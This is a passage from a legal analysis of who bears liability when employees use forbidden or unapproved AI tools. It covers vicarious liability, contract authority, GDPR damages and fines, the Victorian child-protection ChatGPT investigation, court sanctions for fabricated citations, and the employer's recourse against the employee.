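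The ban may matter more to the French employee. In 2000 the Cour de cassation ruled that employees are not personally liable to third parties if they stay within the limits of the task their employer gave them. A claimant could argue that an employee who defies a ban on AI exceeds those limits. The ruling does not settle the point, because the employee in that case, a helicopter pilot whose herbicide had drifted onto a neighbour's plants, had not disobeyed anyone.

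### The employer's own negligence

An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness, for example if it failed to train or supervise staff, or knew that they used chatbots for risky tasks and did nothing. The victim must then prove that the employer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. This is harder than relying on the employee's mistake, so most victims will need this claim only where vicarious liability fails. Vicarious liability fails when the employee acted for private reasons, when no employee did anything wrong, or when a German employer proves that it chose and supervised its staff carefully.

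The Morrisons employees claimed both that the company had breached its own duties and that it was vicariously liable. The trial judge rejected every allegation of breach, and the Supreme Court later ruled out vicarious liability, which left them with no claim.

An employer can hardly claim that it could not foresee unauthorised use, because surveys have reported it for years. What the employer should have done about it is less clear. A law firm that tells staff not to rely on unchecked AI output and reviews their work has probably done enough. A hospital has reason to do more, because a wrong dose can kill. If it bans chatbots but leaves nurses to calculate doses in their heads on an understaffed ward, an injured patient can argue that the hospital made the forbidden tool attractive.

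An unenforced ban can harm the employer's case. The ban shows that the employer recognised the danger, and emails from managers who knew of the use would show that the employer did nothing about it. Such emails may well exist, because the Cybernews survey suggests that direct managers often know of unapproved use.

Causation is often the weakest part of the claim. The nurse can probably divide 5 by 10, and she knew she should check doses. The hospital will say that another training course would not have changed what she did at the end of a long shift. The patient could answer that blocking the chatbot on the ward's computers would have stopped the nurse from using it, but that argument fails if she used her own phone.

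In Germany, an employer can also owe damages under section 823(2) if it is at fault in breaching a statute that protects individuals. A claimant might rely on the AI Act's literacy duty, but it is uncertain whether that duty protects individuals in the required sense. The weaker wording in force since July 2026 has made this argument harder.

The table shows how these rules apply to the four kinds of unauthorised use when an employee doing assigned work makes a careless mistake.

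| Situation | Vicarious liability in England, France and the US | Defence of careful selection and supervision in Germany (tort only) | Claim for the employer's own negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden use | Usually, despite the ban | Good if the employer explained and enforced the ban | Weak if the ban was enforced, stronger if it existed only on paper |
| No rule | Yes | Poor for risky work | Arguable, as staff had no guidance |
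| Tolerated use | Yes | Very poor if senior managers knew | Strong |
| Off-purpose use | Usually | Good if the limit was clear and the employer checked the account | Arguable if the employer could see the use and did not look |

### What the withdrawn directive would have changed

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

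Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. It could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, if the claimant proved the fault and met certain other conditions. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

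The directive would not have harmonised vicarious liability, and it would probably not have helped the patient or the job applicant. Its recitals excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then decided what to do, because such damage can be traced to a human act in the usual way. Both cases fit that description, since the nurse drew up the drug after reading an answer and the recruiter sent the rejections after reading a ranking. The presumption might have helped a victim of an AI agent that acts without anyone approving each step.

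Fault, causation and access to an employer's evidence therefore remain matters of national law, unless another EU rule applies. National law sometimes helps claimants more than the directive would have. German courts, for instance, presume that a gross error in medical treatment caused the patient's injury if the error was of a kind that could cause it, and an unchecked tenfold overdose could well count as a gross error. A company whose files an AI agent has deleted has no comparable rule.

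### When an outsider may rely on what an employee sent

Unauthorised AI use can also commit an employer to a contract. Suppose a sales representative uses a forbidden chatbot to draft a quotation and sends it from her work email without reading it closely. The chatbot has included a 20% discount, though company policy allows only 10%, and the customer accepts.

If the representative was not allowed to offer 20%, she lacked actual authority, but the company may still be bound through apparent authority. The American Law Institute defines this as existing when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal (here the company) said or did. Employees cannot create apparent authority merely by claiming to have authority, but the company gave her a job title, an email address and responsibility for the customer.

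The customer doesn't know that a machine wrote the quotation and has no reason to ask. An internal ban on chatbots can make the customer's belief less reasonable only if the customer knows about it. The representative sent the text as her own statement, just as she would have if a trainee had drafted it.

Whether the employer is liable can depend on the content of the email. A customer quoted €120 for a machine that normally costs €12,000 should suspect an error. A notice that the email was AI-generated and unreviewed might also give the customer reason to check, but a company that regularly does business through such emails will find it hard to disown them.

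Under the American rules, a company can also be liable when it did nothing to suggest that an employee had authority. This applies if an outsider justifiably relied on the belief that a transaction was on the company's behalf, and the company either carelessly caused that belief or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. A manager who learns that an unapproved tool has sent customers wrong prices should therefore tell those customers promptly. If the manager waits for complaints, the company may lose its best argument against liability.

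German law reaches similar results by other means. The Civil Code protects outsiders whom a company has told that someone has authority to act for it. The courts have extended this protection to cases where the company knowingly let someone act for it, or could have noticed and stopped them. Otherwise, a contract made without authority binds the company only if the company ratifies it. Accepting the customer's payment after discovering the error may count as ratification.

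### Purchases and emails by an AI agent

The sales representative sent the message herself, but an AI agent connected to her mailbox could have negotiated the discount without her. Such software is not legally an agent. Under the Restatement, agency is a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another and under that person's control, and normally only a "person" can be given the power to act. Software cannot agree to anything or owe anyone a duty, so courts have to attribute its actions to a person or company.

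In 2012, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that a declaration comes from the person or company that uses a computer system to communicate, not from the system. The case was about an online flight booking. A customer had entered "not yet known" as the second passenger's name, and the airline's computer had confirmed the booking automatically. The court also interpreted the messages as a human recipient would have understood them.

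American legislation on electronic agents mainly ensures that automated contracts are valid. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Neither act specifies whether the person behind an unauthorised agent is the employee or the company. A model law that the United Nations trade law commission adopted in 2024 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. As with the AI Act, it is then unclear whether a company "uses" a tool it has forbidden.

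Ordinary rules on authority often determine whether an employer is bound by a purchase. Suppose an office manager may spend up to €5,000 per order on a supplier's website. She connects a forbidden agent to the company's account and asks it to reorder four boxes of printer paper. It orders 100 boxes for €4,000. She had no authority to let software place orders, but the supplier sees an order within the limit from an account that the company opened. The company is probably bound, unless the supplier should have noticed that an office that always buys four boxes had ordered 100.

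In Germany, the company might try to avoid the contract under section 120 of the Civil Code, which covers declarations that a person or facility has transmitted incorrectly. If it succeeded, it would have to compensate the supplier under section 122 for losses from relying on the order, up to the value of the supplier's interest in the contract. But it is unclear whether section 120 covers an AI agent that decides what to order, because such an agent does more than transmit a message.

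A company may also argue that the other side knew of the mistake and took advantage of it, but this is harder when software acts on both sides. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a trading platform led a program to sell cryptocurrency to two other traders at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the program, and upheld the trades because he had not anticipated the mistake. This approach suits a program that follows fixed rules. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody at its developer decided what it should do with an order for 100 boxes of paper.

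Harmful acts are harder to attribute than contracts. Suppose an employee connects a forbidden agent to her work account and asks it to tidy a shared folder, and it deletes a client's files. In England and the United States, vicarious liability requires a wrong by an employee, and software cannot commit one. The client must therefore show that the employee was careless, for example by giving the agent permission to delete files and not supervising it. The ban helps the client, because an employee who had been warned about agents will find it hard to argue that she could not have foreseen the damage.

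If the employee was reasonably careful and the AI agent did something nobody could have expected, she may have committed no wrong for which the employer could be vicariously liable. Section 831 of the German Civil Code is wider in this respect, because it requires the employee to have caused damage unlawfully but not to have been at fault. German courts have narrowed the employer's liability where the employee took all due care, so the client might still recover nothing in tort. A client who has a contract with the employer would often have a better claim under that contract.

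### Blaming the machine

Companies have so far had little success arguing that they are not responsible for their software's statements. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the journey, but a page it linked to excluded applications made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

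Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was only part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that customers did not have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

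The case gives limited guidance on unauthorised tools. It comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website itself, whereas a company whose employee secretly connects an agent to her mailbox has not chosen to use it. But the tribunal's reasoning about customers still applies. Someone who receives an email from a company's address cannot tell whether an approved tool wrote it, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to find out.

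A Hamburg court took a similar approach to a developer, xAI, in September 2025. On the company's own X account, its chatbot Grok had posted a false statement about a campaign group. The court treated the statement as xAI's and prohibited the company from repeating it.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability, and the fault of others.

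The law may change little in practice. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which the defence had succeeded. It cited *Moffatt* as an attempt, quoting a news report in which the airline called its chatbot a "separate legal entity". In the decision itself, the tribunal used that phrase to describe what the airline's argument amounted to. The committee also stressed that claimants must still prove every element of their case. An industry group and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that courts would exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved, but the final text should prevent this.

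If a forbidden agent deletes a client's files, the bill does not help the client show that the employer "used" the agent. The employer also does not need to blame the AI. It will argue that the employee acted outside the scope of her employment, and the bill does not prevent that defence.

### The nurse's hospital and the recruiter's company

The nurse's patient has a strong claim against the hospital in each of these legal systems. In England and the United States, a ban on chatbots should not matter, because the nurse was doing work the hospital had assigned her. In Germany, the contract for treatment makes the hospital liable for her mistakes even if it supervised her well. A private clinic in France could not satisfy the Cour de cassation's three conditions for escaping liability. Claims against French public hospitals go to the administrative courts under separate rules, but those hospitals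 also normally pay for mistakes their staff make in the course of their work.

The patient may not need to prove that the nurse used a chatbot. He has to show that he received ten times the prescribed dose through carelessness, and the prescription and the medication record may be enough. This is a great advantage over suing the developer, because that claim depends on what the chatbot answered. The chatbot matters mainly if the hospital argues that the nurse acted reasonably by relying on a tool. That might sometimes be true of an approved calculator, but it is very unlikely to be true of a forbidden or unapproved chatbot when she used its answer for an injection without checking for an error that a simple division would have revealed.

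The applicant's claim rests mainly on discrimination law, which applies directly to employers. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the Court of Justice of the EU decided that a job applicant's right to compensation for sex discrimination cannot depend on proving that the employer was at fault. The same reasoning should apply to discrimination based on ethnic origin, for which EU law also requires effective sanctions. The company delegated the selection to its recruiter and acted on her rejections, so it can hardly attribute them to someone else, and its ban on the chatbot does not make the applicant's treatment less discriminatory.

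British law is more lenient towards employers. The Equality Act 2010 treats what employees do in the course of employment as also done by the employer, even if the employer did not know or approve, but it provides a defence if the employer took all reasonable steps to prevent the discrimination. A company that trained its recruiters about bias in AI and blocked public chatbots might succeed with this defence, while one that only published a ban probably would not.

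In the United States, an applicant might also consider suing the chatbot's developer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that the software company Workday could be liable under discrimination law as an agent of employers that used its tools to screen applicants. In 2025 the court allowed age discrimination claims to proceed as a collective action. The agency argument depends on employers having delegated part of the selection to the company. The recruiter's employer delegated nothing to the chatbot's developer, so the applicant would find it hard to argue that the developer was the employer's agent.

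His main problem is evidence. Under EU law, he only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the company must then prove there was none. But a rejection letter establishes very little. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice decided that a rejected applicant has no right under the equality directives to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a complete refusal to provide information can count against the employer. He has a good case if the company investigates his complaint and finds the ranking in the recruiter's account, but he may have no case if she has deleted the conversation.

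The applicant may not receive much even if he wins. *Draehmpaehl* allows national law to cap compensation at three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job anyway, and Germany has such a cap. For a post paying €4,000 a month, the cap is €12,000. The company has an incentive to argue that one of the equally qualified applicants it invited would have been chosen over him, and because there was only one post, this will often be true.

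## Whether a usage policy protects the organisation: data protection rulings and court sanctions

When an employee causes harm with a forbidden chatbot, the employer will usually point to its policy. In tort, a ban on how staff do their work seldom frees the employer from liability. Results vary more under data protection law and the rules for disciplining lawyers. A good policy is useful evidence where the rules require the organisation to take enough care, but a policy that an employee ignored helps little where they require a lawful result.

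### Whose processing it is

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, so a CV may still be covered after the names are deleted. Pasting 200 applications into a chatbot clearly counts as processing.

The recruiter chose the chatbot, but her company collected the applications to fill a vacancy. European regulators generally presume that an organisation controls what its employees do with personal data in the course of its activities, even if they work very independently. The company is therefore the controller under the GDPR. The recruiter is probably the deployer under the AI Act, because that role depends on authority over the tool. An employer can thus be responsible under the GDPR for the personal data its staff type into a chatbot without having a deployer's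 duties under the AI Act.

An employee does not become the controller merely by breaching an instruction. Article 29 forbids people who work under a controller's authority to process data except on its instructions. If every breach made the employee the controller, nobody could break that rule while still working under the controller's authority. The company could object that a controller decides on the means as well as the purpose, and that the recruiter alone decided to send the data to the developer, but that decision would not be enough to make the recruiter the controller.

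The recruiter was still selecting applicants for the company, but responsibility shifts when an employee acts for private purposes. A salesman who enters the customer list into a chatbot to plan a competing business becomes the controller for that use, and his employer may remain responsible only for poor security that made it possible. Authorities have fined individuals on this basis. In 2019 the regulator in the German state of Baden-Württemberg fined a police officer €1,400 for using official databases to get a chance acquaintance's phone number.

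The developer's role depends on the type of account. On an enterprise account, the developer normally processes the data for the customer under the contract that Article 28 requires. On a consumer account, the company has no such contract, and the developer may decide for itself to keep the conversations or train models on them. If it does, it is also a controller, and the company has lost control of its applicants' data.

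The nurse's question raises few of these issues if she typed only the drug's name, dose and concentration, because those details disclose nothing about an identifiable patient. If she had pasted in the patient's record, she would have disclosed health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than ordinary personal data.

### Damages when an employee ignored instructions

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation to compensation from the controller, unless the controller proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. In *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) considered whether an employee's disobedience is enough to prove this.

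The claimant was a self-employed lawyer and a customer of juris, a German legal database. In November 2018 he objected to the use of his data for marketing, except for newsletters. He received two advertising leaflets in January 2019, complained in April, and received another in May. He claimed the cost of a bailiff and a notary, and compensation for losing control of his data. Juris replied that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee had not followed the company's instructions. It argued that it should not be liable if it had met its own duties to organise and secure its data processing.

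The CJEU held that a controller has to ensure that its employees apply its instructions correctly. It cannot escape liability merely by showing that it gave instructions and an employee ignored them. The court reasoned that the right to compensation would otherwise lose much of its effect.

The court did leave controllers a narrow defence. When a person under a controller's authority commits a data breach, the controller must prove that there is no causal link between the damage and any breach of its own duties under Articles 5, 24 and 32. Articles 24 and 32 require appropriate organisational and security measures. If the recruiter's company had blocked chatbots, trained its staff and supplied an approved tool, and she had got round these measures by photographing the CVs with her own phone, the company could argue that its measures were appropriate and that no failing of its own caused the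 disclosure.

The difficulty is that Article 5 requires all processing to be lawful and confidential. An applicant can reply that sending his CV to the developer broke Article 5, and that the company is responsible as the controller, however good its security was. If that reply succeeds, the company has almost no defence for anything staff do as part of their job. The ruling does not settle whether it would succeed. In *Data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024), the law firm Taylor Wessing suggests that a controller can at most argue that the employee acted outside their duties and on their own account, an argument the court did not have to consider.

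A usage policy cannot reduce the compensation an organisation owes either. Compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR covers the damage actually suffered, and the CJEU held that the factors for setting fines, such as negligence, do not apply to it, so a careful company that cannot prove it was not responsible owes as much for the same damage as a careless one.

The sums may still be small. Applicants must prove that they suffered damage, not just that the company broke the law. The damage need not be serious, and even a brief loss of control over their data can count if they show that it actually affected them. The legal publisher Lexxion reports that in a 2023 case about a hack of the Bulgarian tax authority, the court accepted that fear of misuse may be enough. If a national court awarded €100 to each of the 200 applicants, the company would owe €20,000, probably less than its legal fees.

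### Fines require fault, but whose?

The CJEU's *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023) concerned a property group with about 163,000 homes. In 2017 Berlin's data protection authority found that the group was storing tenants' data, including proof of identity and tax and health insurance details, without being able to show that it still needed them. In 2019 the authority fined the parent company about €14.4 million. A Berlin court ended the proceedings because it considered that under German law a company could be fined only for an offence by one of its managers.

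The CJEU held that a company is liable for breaches by anyone who acts "in the course of the business" and on its behalf, and that the authority need not identify the person responsible. The authority can impose a fine only if the breach was intentional or negligent, but management need not have done anything or even known about the breach.

This leaves open whose negligence counts when staff defy a ban. The company will say that it was careful and only the recruiter was at fault. The authority can answer that she was acting on the company's behalf, so her fault is the company's. The court relied on competition law, under which it is enough that someone authorised to act for the business broke the rules. The recruiter was authorised to select applicants, though not to use the chatbot. Germany's data protection authorities had already taken a similar position in 2019, with an exception for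 employees whose acts have nothing to do with the business. On this view, a ban does not prevent a fine, and it may even be evidence that the employee knew she should not have used the chatbot.

The policy matters much more to the size of the fine. Under Article 83 of the GDPR, the authority must consider the technical and organisational measures the company took, how the breach came to light and how well the company cooperated. It can also decide not to fine at all, as the CJEU confirmed in a 2024 ruling that Lexxion summarises, because an authority need not use its corrective powers every time it finds a breach. In that case, a savings bank employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without authorisation, and the bank had disciplined the employee.

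The maximum fine for breaching the basic principles in Article 5 is €20 million or, for a business, 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For security and reporting failures it is €10 million or 2%. Member states may exempt public bodies from these fines, so a public hospital may avoid a fine that a private clinic would face.

*Deutsche Wohnen* could also influence fines under the AI Act. The GDPR does not expressly make fault a condition for a fine but lists it among the factors to consider, and Article 99 of the AI Act does the same. The court inferred the condition from the GDPR's list of factors and the scheme of the law, and a deployer could ask for the same interpretation of Article 99. However, the AI Act expressly requires fault before the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model, which suggests that the legislature left it out elsewhere on purpose.

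### Securing data and reporting breaches

Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk. It also requires the controller to take steps to ensure that staff process data only on its instructions. A policy is one such step, but issuing one does not by itself fulfil the duty.

The CJEU has ruled that a leak does not in itself prove that the controller's measures were inadequate. It decided this in the Bulgarian case about hackers and, in January 2024, in a case about shop staff who handed a customer's documents to the wrong person. But the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate, which will be hard for a company that has never checked whether staff follow its policy.

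If staff disclose personal data without authorisation, the employer may also have a breach to report. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller must normally notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put the people concerned at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell those people as well. The Commission's proposed amendments would extend the deadline to 96 hours and limit notification to high-risk breaches.

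The Dutch data protection authority treats pasting personal data into a chatbot as a data breach. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that in August 2024 the authority described several notifications it had received. In one, an employee of a medical practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot against the employer's instructions. In another, a telecom employee had entered a file that included customers' addresses. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches* advises employers to add such examples to their breach policies and training, since failing to report a breach can lead to a fine. According to the marketing writer Lintermans, in *Privacy and LLMs*, the city of Eindhoven reported in October 2025 that staff had uploaded many files about residents and employees to public AI websites.

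The recruiter's company learned of the chatbot only when an applicant complained, so its 72 hours to report the breach probably started then. One could argue that they started earlier, because the recruiter knew from the beginning what she had done. But the deadline would serve little purpose if it could expire before anyone able to report the breach had heard of it.

These duties may help the rejected applicant get evidence, which is his main problem. If the company concludes that the risk is high, it must tell him that his data went to a chatbot. He can also use his right of access under Article 15 to ask who received his data. In 2023 the CJEU held that a controller must normally name the actual recipients, not just their categories. The company can answer truthfully only if it asks the recruiter, and a false or evasive answer would be a new breach by the company's own management.

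### The child protection report in Victoria

The most detailed official examination of one employee's unauthorised use of AI is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the privacy regulator for the Australian state of Victoria. Corrs' *GenAI in the workplace* calls OVIC the first Australian privacy commissioner to make findings about generative AI at work. The investigation concerns a report that a child protection worker in the state's families department wrote in about September 2023 to help the Children's Court decide whether a young child needed protection. The child's parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against the child.

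The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and to sound more professional, but denied entering personal information. Nobody could check this, because an employer's logs show that someone visited the website but not what they typed. OVIC found it more likely than not that the worker had entered names and sensitive details about the child, the parents and a carer. The suspect passages used names throughout, and someone trying to save time was unlikely to have removed them all and put them back.

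In the worst error, the report recorded that the father had used a doll for sexual purposes, and later counted the doll among the parents' strengths as one of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided. The worker's manager signed off the report and it went to the court. About a week later, a departmental lawyer noticed the odd language and the weak risk assessment, and the department replaced the report. The mistake did not change any decision about the child.

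There were probably other cases. The department reviewed a year of the work unit's cases and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them, although the reviewers often could not tell AI text from poor work. Colleagues said the worker's use had been well known in the team for three or four months. Across the department, nearly 900 of about 7,000 employees had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The chief information officer wrote to them all to ask how they used such tools, and ten replied.

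Victorian law required the department to take "reasonable steps" to keep personal information accurate and secure. The department pointed to its policy on acceptable use of technology, several provisions of which the worker had broken, and to its online courses on privacy, security, the department's values and the public service code of conduct. In May 2023 it had also held three sessions for managers that covered the risks of generative AI. OVIC considered this far from sufficient, because staff could not learn from general rules whether or how to use a new kind of tool, and the managers' sessions did not reach the people who wrote the reports. The department had no specific rules on generative AI, no training on it for ordinary staff and no technical restrictions.

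In October 2023 the department issued guidance that told staff not to enter personal or case information into public tools. The regulator, OVIC, thought the content was broadly suitable, but that advice for staff to make their own risk assessments weakened it. The department also could not see whether anyone followed the guidance. OVIC concluded that the risks in child protection were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone".

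It therefore ordered the department to:

- forbid child protection staff to use external generative AI text tools for work;
- block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026;
- scan regularly for similar new tools, so that it could block those too;
- prevent these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot;
- notify the regulator when each measure was in place;
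- report four times on how well the measures worked.

The department accepted the findings and the order. It could have applied to have the technical measures lifted early, but only with evidence of other effective controls.

An EU authority would not have to follow this decision, but "reasonable steps" is close enough to the GDPR's "appropriate" measures to make it a useful guide. OVIC based the order on the sensitivity of the data and the harm that a wrong assessment could do to a child, so the decision does not mean that every employer must block chatbots. A hospital or a recruiter is nearer to that situation than an advertising agency whose staff use a chatbot for slogans. OVIC's later guidance for the whole public sector, *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), warns that entering personal information into a public tool may also break the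 rules on disclosure and on sending data out of the state.

### The law firm whose policy worked

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama was much more lenient towards an employer in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). The law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prison service against a lawsuit by Frankie Johnson, a prisoner. In May 2025 the firm filed two motions, one to question Johnson under oath and one to make him hand over information. Johnson's lawyers noticed that some of the cited cases did not appear to exist. ChatGPT had produced five false citations across the two motions.

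Matthew Reeves, a partner, had added citations from ChatGPT to the motions without checking any. The firm's general counsel had emailed all its lawyers in June 2023, warning that such tools can produce convincing but wholly inaccurate text. The email required written permission from the head of the practice group before anyone used them for research, and full checks of the results. Reeves admitted that he knew about the restriction and had not complied. William Cranford, who drafted, signed and filed the motions, did not check citations that his supervisors added. William Lunsford, who led the practice group and would have had to give permission, skimmed one motion and did not read the other. Neither knew that Reeves had used ChatGPT.

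Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. They also had to send her order to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases. She thought the fines of a few thousand dollars in earlier cases had plainly failed to deter anyone. The policy counted against Reeves because he had ignored repeated warnings as well as his duty to the court.

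She released the firm without sanction, finding that it had warned its lawyers early and "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct". Its response also impressed her. Butler Snow checked the citations in 40 federal cases involving the lawyers named on the motions, and paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to do the same independently. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations and found no more invented ones. Butler Snow promised more training and a check of every citation before filing, and it did not charge the client for any of this.

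The policy might have protected the firm less if Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure had applied. Federal judges usually punish false legal arguments under this rule, which requires lawyers to make reasonable inquiries before they file. Under it, a firm "must be held jointly responsible" for a breach by a partner or employee unless the circumstances are exceptional. But Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence before trial, and both motions in this case were of that kind. The judge called this gap an apparent accident of drafting. She had to rely on the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or something equivalent, and it is hard to find bad faith in a firm that warned its lawyers against what one of them did.

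If the same citations had appeared in an ordinary motion, Butler Snow would have had to argue that a sound policy is an exceptional circumstance. The firm did not dispute that the court could sanction its lawyers under Rule 11 and asked only for a modest sanction. A sceptical judge might also have noticed that the firm made checking citations before filing a firm-wide procedure only after the scandal, and that the practice group did not routinely carry out the full checks the policy required.

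Other firms have had to pay. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known case of this kind, the judge made two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty under Rule 11. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), which Judge Manasco cites, the plaintiff's law firms had to pay $31,100 towards the other side's costs.

### When the judge's own staff use AI

In October 2025 two federal judges told Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, that their staff's use of AI had led to errors in decisions they had issued that summer and then withdrawn. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against the rules of both his office and the law school. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi said that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order, which was published before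 the usual review.

Neals had forbidden generative AI for legal research and drafting, but only orally, and has since put the ban in writing. The ban made no difference to the parties to the case, because a decision that misquotes the law is wrong whether or not staff were allowed to use the tool. Neals had to withdraw the decision regardless, just as Butler Snow had to replace its motions.

### Care or result

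The table compares what a ban is worth when an employee breaks it while doing the organisation's work.

| Decision | What it depends on | Value of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the controller under the GDPR | Whose purposes the processing serves | None |
| Damages under the GDPR | Whether the controller proves that it is not responsible | Not enough alone |
| Fine under the GDPR | Fault, then the measures taken | Uncertain as a defence, useful for the amount |
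| Order under Victorian privacy law | Whether the organisation took reasonable steps | Good only if specific and backed by controls that fit the risk |
| Sanction on a US law firm under the court's inherent power | Bad faith | Very good |
| Sanction on a US law firm under Rule 11 | A lawyer's breach, unless circumstances are exceptional | Uncertain |
| Whether a motion or judgment can stand | Whether it is correct | None |

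Butler Snow's policy was better than the Victorian department's because it dealt specifically with AI and reached everyone it concerned. But the legal test probably mattered more to the outcomes. Under her bad-faith test, the Alabama judge would very likely have released the department too, since it was slow and vague rather than dishonest. OVIC would hardly have accepted an email from two years earlier as enough if a law firm's lawyers had pasted the files of abused children into ChatGPT.

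There are reasons for both kinds of test. A sanction is meant to change behaviour, so punishing a firm that has done what it reasonably could achieves little. The applicant's loss, which compensation is meant to repair, is the same whether the company had an excellent policy or none. The recruiter's company could therefore avoid a fine from the data protection authority because it blocked chatbots and reported the breach promptly, but still have to compensate the applicants for the same disclosure.

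## What the worker pays and what the provider's terms exclude

Once the recruiter's company has compensated the applicants, it will want someone else to share the cost. It could claim against the recruiter, who broke the rule, but German law limits how much an employer can recover from an employee, and English employers seldom try. It could also claim against the developer, whose chatbot produced the biased ranking, but the developer's terms may limit its liability on a free account to about €100. The company may also have insurance.

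### What an outsider can claim from the employee

Vicarious liability gives the victim a second defendant but does not release the employee. In England and Germany, the nurse is personally liable for her negligence, so the patient can sue her, the hospital or both. He will normally choose the hospital because it has more money. French law protects employees who stay within the limits of their task, but it is unsettled whether an employee who defies a ban is still within those limits.

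Employees who discriminate at work face greater personal liability in Britain than in Germany. Britain's Equality Act 2010 makes them liable alongside their employer, and only the employer can use the defence of having taken all reasonable steps. A company with excellent training could therefore defend a claim successfully, leaving a recruiter as the only defendant. Under Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, a job applicant claims compensation from the employer.

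Under German law, an employee who has to compensate an outsider can require her employer to cover the share it would have to bear if the loss were divided between the two of them. This right is worth little if the employer is insolvent.

### When the employer can recover its loss

The English rule comes from *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957). A lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father and then sued the son in the company's name. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the son had to repay the money, because employees implicitly promise to do their work with reasonable care.

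Employers rarely use this right. After criticism of the case, insurers agreed not to sue employees who had injured a colleague unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. The agreement does not protect an employee who has harmed a patient or a job applicant, but few employees could pay a large claim, and suing one would alarm the rest of the staff. Judges may also refuse to allow such a claim, as the Court of Appeal did in *Morris v Ford Motor Co* (1973), when a contractor that had to cover Ford's liability tried to pursue the Ford worker who had caused the accident.

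German courts scale the employee's share of the loss to her fault:

- For slight negligence, she pays nothing.
- For ordinary negligence, the court divides the loss between her and the employer.
- For gross negligence, she normally pays everything, but the court can reduce the amount if it is out of proportion to her pay.
- For intentional harm, she pays everything.

Courts divide the loss by considering how risky the work was, what the employee earns and whether the employer could have insured the risk. The employer must prove that the employee was at fault. It also cannot use a contract to change these rules to the employee's disadvantage, so a clause in an AI policy that makes staff "fully liable" for damage caused by unapproved tools has no effect.

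Defying a ban does not by itself count as intentional harm. In 2002 the Federal Labour Court considered the case of a trainee who had caused damage with a forklift truck he was not allowed to drive. It held that the employee's fault must relate to the damage as well as to the broken instruction. The recruiter broke the ban on purpose, but she did not intend to discriminate against anyone. Disclosing the applicants' data is harder to excuse, because she knew she was sending their CVs to an outside company. A court could therefore treat the losses from the discrimination and the disclosure differently.

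Two other rulings by the same court suggest how much a grossly negligent worker may have to pay. In 2010 it made a part-time cleaner pay a year's wages, less than €4,000, after she pressed the wrong button on an MRI scanner and caused damage many times greater. In 1997 it held an anaesthetist fully liable for giving a patient blood of the wrong group, because she had ignored several basic checks. The nurse's unchecked overdose resembles the anaesthetist's case more than the cleaner's, though a hospital that left her to calculate doses on an understaffed ward would bear part of the blame.

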